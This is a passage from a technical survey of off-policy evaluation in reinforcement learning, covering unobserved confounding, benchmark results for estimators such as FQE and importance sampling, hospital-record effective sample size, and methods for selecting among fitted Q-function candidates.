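Even if the environment and logging policy stay constant, estimates can be wrong when something outside the recorded state influences both the logged action and what happens next. Suppose that, at each step of the two-state example, a hidden condition is favourable half the time, and action 1 leads to H only when it is favourable. The people making the logged decisions can see the condition, and they choose action 1 in 80% of favourable cases and 20% of unfavourable ones. In the log, action 1 then leads to H 80% of the time, but it would do so only 50% of the time under a target policy that ignores the condition. The target policy's true value is 4.05, but estimators that use only the recorded states and actions converge to 6.48.

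If the hidden condition is drawn afresh at each step, the recorded process is still Markov, so a test of the Markov condition would not detect the problem. Importance sampling would give the right answer if the log contained the actual probabilities of 80% and 20%, but records of human decisions rarely include them.

Uehara and colleagues describe three approaches. The first gives a range of possible values, based on an assumed limit on how much hidden factors can change the odds of an action. In the example, the favourable condition raises the odds of action 1 from 1 to 4. Allowing for a factor of 4 gives a range from 4.05 to 7.09, which just includes the true value, while a factor of 2 gives 5.67 to 6.89, which excludes it. An analyst cannot tell from the log which limit is right. Additional assumptions can narrow the range. For example, *Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions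 under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) assumes that hidden factors affect only one known step.

Another approach keeps the Markov assumption and uses *proxies*, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden factor. A third treats the hidden factor as part of an unobserved state and can also use proxies. Both can recover a single value instead of a range, but only under assumptions that are hard to check. Tennenholtz, Shalit and Mannor (2020), for instance, require certain matrices of observed probabilities to be invertible.

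### Incomplete states

A record can also omit part of the state that did not influence the logged actions. Trajectory importance sampling then remains valid, despite its high variance, because its weights depend only on the probabilities of those actions. Li and colleagues note that the Markov condition can be tested, and they recommend combining measurements from several time points into one state. For the septic shock records, this would mean adding readings from earlier hours. A longer history makes the Markov condition more plausible but each state rarer in the log.

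If the full state is visible at some steps, the analyst can limit the action ratios to the stretches between those steps. Xie and colleagues tested this in a process where the state was visible only at every other step. The behaviour policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy chose them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The second moment of the full trajectory weight is about 5 million over 50 steps, compared with 1.85 over two steps. Their adapted estimator was more accurate than both weighted and unweighted importance sampling at long horizons.

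## How the estimators did in benchmarks and against real outcomes, from 2014

Researchers can't measure an estimate's error from the log alone, so they usually use a simulator. They generate a log with one policy, compute an estimate from it, then run the target policy many times and average its returns. With enough runs, this average has negligible sampling error, so they treat it as the true value.

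### Scores that can disagree

The simplest score is the distance between the estimate and the true value. But people often use off-policy evaluation to choose among policies, and then the order of the estimates matters more than how close each one is to the true value. *Rank correlation* is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order and −1 if they reverse it. *Regret@k* measures how much value is lost by keeping only the k policies with the highest estimates. It is the true value of the best policy overall minus the true value of the best policy among those k.

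The table shows invented estimates for four policies.

| | True value | Estimator X | Estimator Y | Estimator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 8.4 | 20 | 12 |
| Policy B | 9 | 8.5 | 19 | 5 |
| Policy C | 8 | 8.6 | 18 | 6 |
| Policy D | 7 | 8.7 | 17 | 9 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Rank correlation | | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Regret@1 | | 3 | 0 | 0 |

X has the smallest error but gives the worst policy the highest estimate. Y is ideal for choosing among the four policies, but if the current policy is known to earn 12, Y's estimates wrongly put all four above it. Z gives the best policy the highest estimate but is of little use for ranking the other three.

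*DT²* (2026) uses fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) to compare pairs of policies, on the grounds that its biases tend to cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. They cancel completely if both policies are overestimated by the same amount, but in practice the cancellation is less reliable. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) compares a learned simulator's estimates with the true success rates of language-model agents. In one group of five policies, the true rates ranged from 0.07 to 0.17 and the estimates from 0.36 to 0.51, with only one pair in the wrong order. In another group, the true rates ranged from 0 to 0.25, but all the estimates lay between 0.77 and 0.79.

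### Thirty-three estimators in eight environments

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared four forms of importance sampling, eight direct methods and 21 hybrids. The direct methods include FQE, the state-ratio method and a fitted model of the process. The hybrids combine a fitted Q-function with trajectory weights, as the doubly robust estimator and MAGIC do. The environments ranged from small graphs to a driving game observed as pixels, with horizons from 2 to 1,000 steps. Because Voloshin and colleagues generated the logs themselves, they could vary one condition at a time, such as the difference between the logging and evaluated policies. They estimated the evaluated policy's true value from 10,000 runs and repeated each experiment ten times.

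No estimator or family of estimators was consistently best. The table shows how often some of them came within 10% of the best result, and when Voloshin and colleagues recommend using them.

| Estimator | Near the best | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE | 30.0% | Severely misspecified function classes or states |
| FQE | 23.7% | Random environments, very different policies |
| State-ratio method | 19.0% | Long horizons, similar policies, a good kernel |
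| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% | Short horizons, similar policies |

Hybrids improved on direct methods when data were plentiful or part of the state was hidden. They often did worse than the Q-function alone when data were scarce, transitions were random or the behaviour policy was estimated. This fits the variance formula for the doubly robust estimator, in which cumulative action ratios multiply the randomness of later states.

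Voloshin and colleagues also questioned the belief that long horizons are the main problem. They started with a short horizon and similar policies, then raised the largest possible trajectory weight by the same amount in two ways. Lengthening the trajectories multiplied the error by about 10, while making the policies more different multiplied it by about 100. In the driving game, which has 1,000 steps and pixel images, no direct method convincingly beat a plain average of the logged data.

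### The deep benchmark of 2021

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) used simulated robots with continuous actions and provided 10 to 96 target policies per task. Its benchmark, DOPE, has two parts. In the part based on the RL Unplugged datasets, the logs come from agents that were still learning, so they cover many situations, and the target policies were trained on the same logs. The part based on the D4RL datasets is harder. Its logs include human demonstrations, random behaviour and the narrow behaviour of experts, and the target policies come from separate training runs.

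The table gives medians across the tasks for four model-free estimators. Absolute errors are in units of return, so they cannot be compared between the two parts. Regret ranges from 0 for choosing the best policy to 1 for choosing the worst.

| Estimator | RL Unplugged: error | RL Unplugged: rank correlation | D4RL: error | D4RL: rank correlation | D4RL: regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQE with squared loss | 27.9 | 0.70 | 398 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
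| Weighted doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 | 412 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 604 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Occupancy ratio (Yang and colleagues' best variant) | 31.4 | −0.11 | 530 | −0.19 | 0.38 |

On D4RL, importance sampling had the largest median error and the lowest median regret. Fu and colleagues still name FQE as best on regret, because they average over tasks instead of taking the median. The averages over the 39 datasets are nearly equal, at 0.29 for FQE and 0.30 for importance sampling.

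Implementation mattered about as much as the choice of family. A second version of FQE, which predicts the whole distribution of returns, had a median error of 12.7 on RL Unplugged, less than half that of the version in the table. The best method there was a learned model of the process, with an error of 9.7 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Fu and colleagues suggest that FQE and learned models benefit from years of engineering for policy learning in similar environments. The test also put importance sampling at a disadvantage, because the behaviour policy had to be estimated and deterministic target policies were given random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a logged action slightly different from the target policy's choice got almost no weight.

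There were exceptions. Importance sampling ranked policies for a running humanoid very well, with a correlation of 0.91, while FQE with squared loss had a correlation of about zero. Where the distributional FQE failed, it severely overestimated poor policies, and this kind of bias does not cancel when policies are compared. For a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze), no estimator had a low absolute error.

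### The same tasks in 2025 and 2026

Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (*STITCH-OPE*, 2025) evaluated ten of DOPE's target policies on each of three D4RL datasets, using 768-step trajectories and γ = 0.99. Two of the datasets also appear in Fu and colleagues' table of rank correlations, so the results on those two can be compared.

| Estimator | Hopper, 2021 | Hopper, 2025 | Walker2d, 2021 | Walker2d, 2025 | HalfCheetah, 2025 |
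|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | −0.29 | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Doubly robust | −0.31 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.48 |
| Importance sampling | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Occupancy ratio | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The 2021 correlations have standard deviations of about 0.3, and the two papers used different discount factors and different occupancy-ratio methods. Even so, the change from −0.31 to 0.69 for the doubly robust estimator on one dataset is a reason not to treat either column as a property of the estimator. The 2025 results also don't support a general preference for FQE, which had neither the lowest error nor the highest correlation of the four on any of these datasets. Goli and colleagues' method generates short stretches of trajectory with a diffusion model and joins them. Its correlations were 0.76, 0.63 and 0.87, so on these tasks a model-based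 method was well ahead of most model-free ones.

Policies for tasks such as AntMaze are often *hierarchical*, which means they choose a subsidiary policy, such as walking to a certain point, and follow it for many steps. The next action then depends on the current subsidiary policy as well as on the state. Deng and Hanna (2026) explain in *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* that ordinary FQE treats the policy as if it chose a new subsidiary policy at every step. That is a different policy with a different value, and more data cannot remove the difference. Deng and Hanna add the current subsidiary policy to the state. The log doesn't need to record it, because each transition provides a regression target for every possible subsidiary policy. On AntMaze and a manipulation task, the better of their two versions had a much lower mean squared error than importance sampling.

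*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applied FQE to camera images instead of lists of joint positions, fitting the Q-function on top of a pretrained vision network. On four groups of simulated manipulation tasks, the estimates were off by 2% to 6% of the true value. With a smaller vision network trained from scratch, the error on the longest tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Three video-based simulators missed by more than 50% on those tasks, because their errors accumulate as they generate each trajectory. In a test with five tasks in a row, however, FQE estimated that the robot would complete all five 54% of the time, but it actually did so 76% of the time. Deng and colleagues attribute such underestimates to having little data on the later tasks.

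### A network trained on synthetic decision processes

The estimators so far treat each log separately. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* instead trains one network, InCOPE, on thousands of synthetic problems. Each problem consists of a random decision process, a log from one policy, a target policy and the exact value of that target policy. The network learns to predict the value from the log and the target policy. For a new problem, it uses these two inputs to make one prediction without further training, much as a language model uses examples in its prompt.

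The network takes as input the target policy's probabilities and summaries of the log for each state-action pair, such as visit counts and average rewards. It averages its internal representations over the target policy's actions and passes the result back along the estimated transitions, a learned version of repeated Bellman updates. Because training minimises squared error, the ideal prediction is the average true value over all synthetic problems that would produce the same inputs, weighted by their probability. The method is therefore Bayesian, with the problem generator as its prior.

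The 2026 tests covered grid navigation, tumour treatment, vehicle dispatch and a simulated sepsis process built from hospital records. The logs had 4 to 160 trajectories. The table shows mean absolute errors. The last row comes from a separate test set, on which the full network's errors were close to those in the table.

| Method | Grid | Tumour | Dispatch | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
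| FQE | 0.98 | 2.33 | 13.25 | 0.47 |
| Fitted model of the process | 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| InCOPE, trained for the domain | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| InCOPE, trained and tested without the log | 0.81 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.09 |

Much of the advantage seems to come from learning what values are typical in each domain. In three of the four domains, a network that had learned this but never saw the log (last row) had a lower error than the best conventional estimator. This use of prior knowledge is legitimate, but it depends on training problems that resemble the real one. When the training problems had random rewards instead of realistic ones, the error rose from 0.76 to 1.68 on the grid and from 0.66 to 3.83 for tumour treatment. In vehicle dispatch, the fitted model's error was almost as low as InCOPE's once the log had 24 trajectories.

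InCOPE works only with finite sets of states and actions and a known, finite horizon. To estimate an infinite-horizon value, an analyst therefore has to truncate the horizon, at about 460 steps when γ = 0.99 for the 1% accuracy used earlier. The analyst would also have to group continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, into a limited number of states, which can destroy the Markov property.

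### What simulated benchmarks cannot show

Most simulators record the complete state, follow rules that don't change over time, and have no hidden variables that influence the logged actions. Good scores on them are therefore weak evidence that an estimator will be accurate when there are hidden causes or drift, the main concerns with hospital records. Voloshin and colleagues also used only behaviour policies that gave a positive probability to every action the target policy could take, so they did not test what happens when the behaviour policy never takes one of those actions.

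Popular benchmarks also avoid some of the statistical difficulties. In the 2021 version of their paper, Voloshin and colleagues point out that the usual robot simulators and Atari games are mostly deterministic. When a state and action always lead to the same next state, least squares on the Bellman equation avoids the bias that random transitions cause. An estimator prone to this bias can therefore do well on these benchmarks but fail on patient data.

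A simulator also lets researchers tune an estimator against the policy's true value, as in the tests of GradientDICE. Fu and colleagues tuned one occupancy-ratio method this way on a single task, then kept the same settings for the other tasks.

### Estimates checked by deployment

The direct way to test an offline estimate is to run the policy and compare the result with the estimate. Few studies report both, because of the cost and risk of deployment that *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2021) describes. A company that has already run two policies side by side can use each policy's log to estimate the other's value, then compare that estimate with the recorded outcome.

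*Offline Policy Evaluation across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) used an unbiased offline method to compare policies for sequencing the material in a game, then tested the most promising ones on 2,000 students. The learned adaptive policy improved an achievement-based reward by 32% over random and expert-designed sequences. This is good evidence that offline evaluation can identify a policy that works better for real people, though the experiment tests the choice of policy more directly than the accuracy of its estimated value.

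Deng and colleagues compared estimated values with actual success rates on a real robot arm that stacks blocks. Their log contained 150 human demonstrations and 100 attempts by a policy other than the three target policies. A vision-language model labelled each attempt as a success or failure from its final image, with 83% accuracy. The target policies' actual success rates were 33%, 58.5% and 81%. The FQE estimates were off by an average of 7.5% of the true value, equivalent to about 4 percentage points for the middle policy, compared with 10.3% for the best video-based simulator. The correlation between estimated and true rates was 0.90, but three policies this far apart are not hard to rank. The trajectories averaged about 500 steps, so the test covered a fairly long horizon, though without discounting.

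Deployment tests tend to make estimators look too optimistic, because people usually deploy the policy with the highest estimate. Suppose ten policies all have a true value of 8, and each estimate is unbiased with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 9.5 on average, so the deployed policy will return about 1.5 less than its estimate on average, even though the estimator is unbiased. Re-estimating the chosen policy on data that wasn't used to choose it removes this bias.

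### Hospital records and the effective sample size

Researchers who evaluate treatment policies on past records usually cannot run the policy at all. Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used sepsis treatment to show how little of a large dataset may bear on the question. After importance weighting, a few patients can carry most of the weight. The *effective sample size* measures this:

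n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

Here w_i is the weight of patient i's trajectory. n_eff equals the number of patients if all weights are equal, and 1 if one patient has all the weight. In the two-state example, 1,000 trajectories with 10 actions each have an effective sample size of about 1,000/141, or 7.

The loss is especially severe for a deterministic treatment rule, because a patient's weight drops to zero as soon as the physician departs from it. If physicians agree with the rule in 90% of hours, independently from one hour to the next, about 122 of 1,000 patients still have nonzero weight after 20 hours and 5 after 50. The remaining patients may also be unusual, since physicians most easily agree with the rule when a patient needs little treatment.

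A small effective sample size is a clear warning that an estimate may be unreliable, but an estimate with a large one can still be unreliable because the formula uses only the trajectories in the log, and important ones may be missing. FQE has no trajectory weights, and it returns a value no matter how few patients were treated as the policy recommends. When there are few such patients, the value depends on the assumptions about the other patients that are built into the function class.

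Newer hospital studies limit the weights in several ways. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluates its policies with a doubly robust estimator and FQE. The study estimates how often clinicians chose each of 25 treatment combinations and raises any probability below 0.0001 to roughly that level. A single decision could still multiply a patient's weight by almost 10,000, so the main analysis also truncates the ratios, but a secondary analysis does not. At a second hospital site, the study reduces the choice to five vasopressor doses and restricts the target policy to treatments with enough overlap. This makes the estimate more stable, but it then applies to the restricted policy rather than the one originally proposed.

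## Choosing among estimates without the true value, from 2021

An analyst who runs fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) with several networks and learning rates gets several Q-functions, which may imply very different values. Without a simulator, the analyst can't check them against the true value to find the best one. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation because people use off-policy evaluation to tune policy learning, but the evaluation methods have their own settings to tune.

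### Why held-out data are not enough

In ordinary regression, one compares each model's predictions with the observed outcomes, or labels, in held-out data. A predicted Q(s, a) has no label, because the rewards logged after (s, a) depend on the behaviour policy's later actions. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) say that this lack of labels separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning. An occupancy ratio has no label either, since the log does not record how often the target policy would visit each state-action pair.

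A tempting substitute is the average squared temporal-difference (TD) error on held-out transitions. For a candidate q, let Y = r + γq(s′, π), and let m(s, a) be the average of Y given s and a. The TD error is then (m − q) + (Y − m). Since Y − m averages to zero given s and a, the cross term disappears when we square and average:

E_ν[ (Y − q)² ] = E_ν[ (m − q)² ] + E_ν[ Var(Y | s, a) ]

The *squared Bellman error*, (m − q)², is zero for the true Q-function. In ordinary regression, the variance of Y would be the noise in the outcomes, which is the same for every model. Here Y contains q, so its variance differs between candidates. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) warns that the variance therefore can't be ignored as a constant. It favours candidates that give similar values to different next states.

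For example, suppose a process moves from a start state to state G or state B with equal probability and no reward. G gives a reward of 10, B gives 0, and the process then ends. At γ = 0.9, the start state has value 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The table compares the true values with a candidate estimate whose values for G and B are too close together.

| | Share of log | True values | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
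| Start | 1/2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| G | 1/4 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 4 |
| Squared Bellman error | | 0 | 5.18 |
| Variance | | 10.13 | 1.62 |
| Squared TD error | | 10.13 | 6.80 |

The wrong candidate overestimates the policy's value by a third but has the lower squared TD error, and more data would not change this ranking.

Two independent next states from the same state-action pair would remove the bias, as they would for least squares on the Bellman equation, because one could multiply their TD errors instead of squaring one. With the true values, the TD error at the start is 4.5 or −4.5 with equal probability, so the product of two independent errors averages to zero. Logs seldom contain two such draws, a difficulty called the *double-sampling problem*.

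Even the exact Bellman error is only a proxy for accuracy. At γ = 0.99, a function that is too high by 10 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.1 everywhere, because most of the excess cancels between successive states. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) concludes that the Bellman error cannot rank value functions by accuracy, even with data from the target policy. For the best policy's Q-function, a bound by Zitovsky and colleagues allows the error to be up to 1,000 times the root mean square Bellman error if the rarest state-action pair makes up 1% of the data and γ = 0.99.

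### A separate regression for each candidate

Zitovsky and colleagues estimate the Bellman error with an additional regression. They fit the candidates on 80% of the trajectories and hold out the other 20%. For each candidate, they regress Y on s and a in the 80% to estimate m, then average the squared difference between this estimate and the candidate over the held-out 20%. They designed the method for the best policy's Q-function, but it also works for a fixed target policy if Y uses that policy's average next value.

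Ordinary validation can tune this regression because its label, Y, is known for every transition once the candidate is fixed. However, the method needs a new regression for every candidate, and any error in that regression affects the candidate's score. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that choosing the regression's function class creates another unsolved selection problem. An earlier method by Farahmand and Szepesvári adds an upper bound on the regression's error to each candidate's score, but *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) points out that the method assumes this bound is given.

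### Comparing candidates on a partition

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, avoid choosing a function class by building one from the candidates themselves. Their method, *BVFT* (batch value-function tournament), appeared at a conference in 2021. To score candidate i against candidate j, it takes these steps:

1. Round the values of both candidates to a grid.
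2. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if candidate i gives them the same rounded value and candidate j does too.
3. Average Y for candidate i over the logged transitions in each group.
4. Compute the root mean square difference between these averages and candidate i.

BVFT takes each candidate's worst result against any other candidate as its final score and selects the candidate with the lowest score. With 20 possible values there are at most 400 groups, however many states the process has. If the start state in the example were replaced by a thousand states with the same prospects, each logged once, BVFT would put them all in one group and average out the noise in Y.

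If one of the two candidates is the true Q-function, it is constant within each group, apart from rounding. Averaging within groups cannot increase the largest difference between two functions, so the true Q-function is the only fixed point of a Bellman update followed by averaging. With enough data, the true function therefore scores about zero against every other candidate, and each of the others fails at least its comparison with the true function. Comparisons between two wrong candidates do not change this result.

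The guarantee requires every possible next state to be common in the log, the strict condition discussed in the section on coverage. It also requires a lot of data, since halving the permitted error takes 16 times as many transitions. Choosing the grid is another difficulty. Zhang and Jiang, who adapted BVFT to policy evaluation, prove that the score reduces to the squared TD error if the grid is so fine that every group contains a single transition. Too fine a grid adds variance and too coarse a grid adds rounding error, so they try several grids and keep the one with the smallest loss.

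### Candidates as test functions

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, replace the partition with LSTDQ, the least-squares method that solves Aθ = b. They use two candidates, Q_i and Q_j, as the features. If one of them is the true Q-function, the correct coefficients are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and one only has to check which of these satisfies the equations. Extending this to all candidates gives *LSTD-Tournament*, which chooses the i that minimises

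max_k | average of Q_k(s, a) [ r + γQ_i(s′, π) − Q_i(s, a) ] |

The candidates thus serve as their own critic class. The random next state enters the loss unsquared, so its noise averages out. In the example, the loss is 0 for the true values and 3.65 for the wrong candidate. Halving the permitted error takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times for BVFT, and there is no grid to choose.

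The error bound is inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of A, which approaches zero as two candidates become nearly proportional. Candidates trained with similar settings are often nearly proportional. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, illustrate the problem with γ = 0 and candidates of the form 10,000F + tG, where F and G vary independently between states, t ranges from −1 to 1, and the true function has t = 0. Multiplying the TD errors by a candidate amplifies their noise because the shared part, 10,000F, is large. With 4,096 transitions, this noise gives the products for the true function a standard deviation of about 31, while the part that carries information about t is at most 2.

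In their experiments, Liu and colleagues instead used each candidate and its differences from the others as test functions, and divided each test function by its standard deviation. The part the candidates share cancels in the differences. But if a test function varies mainly in rare states missing from the validation data, its estimated standard deviation is too small, and dividing by it inflates the score. Van der Laan and colleagues construct a case in which this inflation leads to choosing a poor candidate over an almost perfect one.

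### Pairwise Bellman validation

The method of van der Laan and colleagues, *pairwise Bellman validation* (PBV), also uses differences between candidates, but for another reason. Let e = Q_i − Q be the unknown error of candidate i. Its average TD error given s and a is −(e(s, a) − γE[e(s′, π) | s, a]). Multiplying this by e and averaging over the log gives, apart from the sign,

E_ν[ e(s, a) ( e(s, a) − γ e(s′, π) ) ]

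which grows with the square of e. The candidate's own error would therefore be an ideal test function. The difference h = Q_i − Q_j equals this error if Q_j is correct, and approximates it if Q_j is close. Since nobody knows which rival is closest, PBV tries them all. The score of candidate i against rival j is

| average of h(s, a) [ r + γQ_i(s′, π) − Q_i(s, a) ] | − ¼ | average of h(s, a) [ h(s, a) − γh(s′, π) ] |

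and PBV chooses the candidate whose highest score is lowest. In the example, the wrong candidate scores 5.45 − 1.36 = 4.09 against the true values, whose own highest score is 0.

The subtracted penalty matters when no candidate is exactly right. Suppose there is one state, γ = 0, the true value is 10, and the candidates are 11, 8.3 and 6. Without the penalty, the best candidate, 11, scores 5 because its distance from 6 makes h large. The candidate 8.3 is chosen because it has a lower score, 4.59. The penalty grows with the square of h, which reduces the influence of distant candidates. With it, 11 scores 0.88 and 8.3 scores 2.77, so 11 is chosen. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that without the penalty, the chosen candidate's error can be any multiple of the best candidate's.

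The unweighted version assumes *coercivity*: for some positive κ,

| E_ν[ h(s, a) ( h(s, a) − γh(s′, π) ) ] | ≥ κ E_ν[ h(s, a)² ]

for the differences h between the best candidate and the others. Both sides shrink together as candidates become more alike, so near-proportional candidates cause no trouble. If the log follows the target policy's own long-run distribution, κ is at least 1−γ. Otherwise the condition can fail. In the one-feature process on which FQE diverged, candidates that are multiples of the feature have κ = 0 at γ = 5/6, so the test cannot distinguish them.

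The importance-weighted version multiplies each term in both averages by the occupancy ratio. As in weighted FQE, Bellman updates then shrink differences between Q-functions under the measure used for the test, so κ is at least 1 − √γ without further assumptions about the log. In the one-feature process, if the target policy starts from the logged states, weighting raises κ from 0 to 0.15. However, the analyst must estimate the ratio, and errors in that estimate add to the error of the chosen Q-function.

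### Choosing an occupancy ratio

To choose among fitted ratios, van der Laan and colleagues test the flow equation instead of the Bellman equation. The test function for candidate w_a against rival w_b is a difference of logarithms, ℓ = log w_a − log w_b, and the score starts from

| average of w_a(s, a) [ ℓ(s, a) − γℓ(s′, π) ] − (1−γ) × average of ℓ(s_0, π) |

For the true ratio, this is zero on average for every ℓ. Logarithms are suitable because the adjoint Bellman update, on which FORE is based, shrinks the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true ratio by a factor of γ. If w_b is the true ratio, the expression is at least 1−γ times the divergence of w_a from w_b. The penalty is (1−γ)/4 times the average of (√w_a − √w_b)². In the original two-state example, a constant weight of 1 scores about 0.80 against the true ratio, and the true ratio's own highest score is 0.

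The guarantee for this version assumes that the candidate ratios are positive and bounded, and that the log covers the starting pairs and every pair the target policy could reach one step after a logged pair. This version doesn't need coercivity or well-conditioned matrices.

### Results on Hopper and the deep benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested selection on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They varied the simulator's gravity or noise to create 15 versions and used each version's Q-function as a candidate. This let them control the candidates' errors, which is hard when FQE produces the candidates. With 3,200 transitions, LSTD-Tournament was reliable, while methods that sometimes beat it failed badly in other versions. BVFT mostly made the same choices as the squared TD error, probably because there was too little data to form useful groups. Selection was hardest when the candidates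 differed moderately, because very similar candidates give similar values and very different ones are easy to tell apart.

Van der Laan and colleagues reused these candidates and added two tests with 60 FQE candidates per case. One used a Hopper log in which a randomly chosen policy, sometimes the target, controlled each trajectory. The other used four robots from the 2021 deep benchmark, with 220 combinations of robot, dataset and target policy. The table shows the mean absolute error of the chosen value, again with 3,200 validation transitions. Hopper errors are in units of return. Benchmark errors are divided by the difference between the best and worst target policies' true values.

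| Method | Hopper, main | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, mixed log | Deep benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBV, unweighted | 1.78 | 5.26 | 16.61 | 0.599 |
| PBV, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 12.85 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised differences | 3.09 | 8.04 | 14.55 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, original | 2.46 | 6.50 | 16.05 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 99.01 | 0.733 |

Every column gives clear evidence against squared TD error, but the evidence for PBV over LSTD-Tournament is weaker. On the main Hopper test, unweighted PBV reduced the error by 0.69 compared with the original LSTD-Tournament, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.15. With poor coverage, the interval for the same comparison includes zero. On the deep benchmark, PBV only roughly matched the original LSTD-Tournament, which had a slightly lower error. Removing PBV's penalty raised the error by 21% on the main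 Hopper test but lowered it by 1.6% on the benchmark.

Weighting helped on the mixed log, though the interval for the gain over unweighted PBV includes zero. It hurt on the main Hopper test. These results use *tempered* weights, the fifth root of the estimated ratio, which are less extreme than the ratio itself. Across five groups of tests, using the full ratio raised the value error by about 50% on average. A more accurate ratio did not reliably help. The logarithmic method chose more accurate ratios than a version of LSTD-Tournament for ratios, but on the main Hopper test its choices led to a value error of 2.31, compared with 1.90 for the tournament's choices.

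### When every candidate is poor

All these methods choose from a given list, and Xie and Jiang remark that little can be done if every algorithm on the list has produced a bad result. PBV's guarantees only limit the chosen Q-function's error relative to the best candidate's, and the limits are loose. Even with unlimited data from the target policy's own long-run distribution, they allow an error 9.7 times the best candidate's at γ = 0.9, and 29 times at γ = 0.99.

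The error of about 0.6 on the deep benchmark is larger than the error from always guessing the midpoint of the range, which is at most 0.5. Using 16 times as many validation transitions hardly changed the 0.6 figure. When van der Laan and colleagues collected new logs in which the target policy controlled about one trajectory in eleven, and fitted new candidates to them, the error of unweighted PBV fell to 0.09. Better data for fitting the candidates affected the error far more than the choice between PBV and LSTD-Tournament did.

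Validation data from the same log also cannot reveal errors at state-action pairs that the log lacks. If the log of the two-state example lacks the pair (H, 1), candidates that assume different rewards for that pair can all have zero TD error on every held-out transition, and none of these scores distinguishes them.
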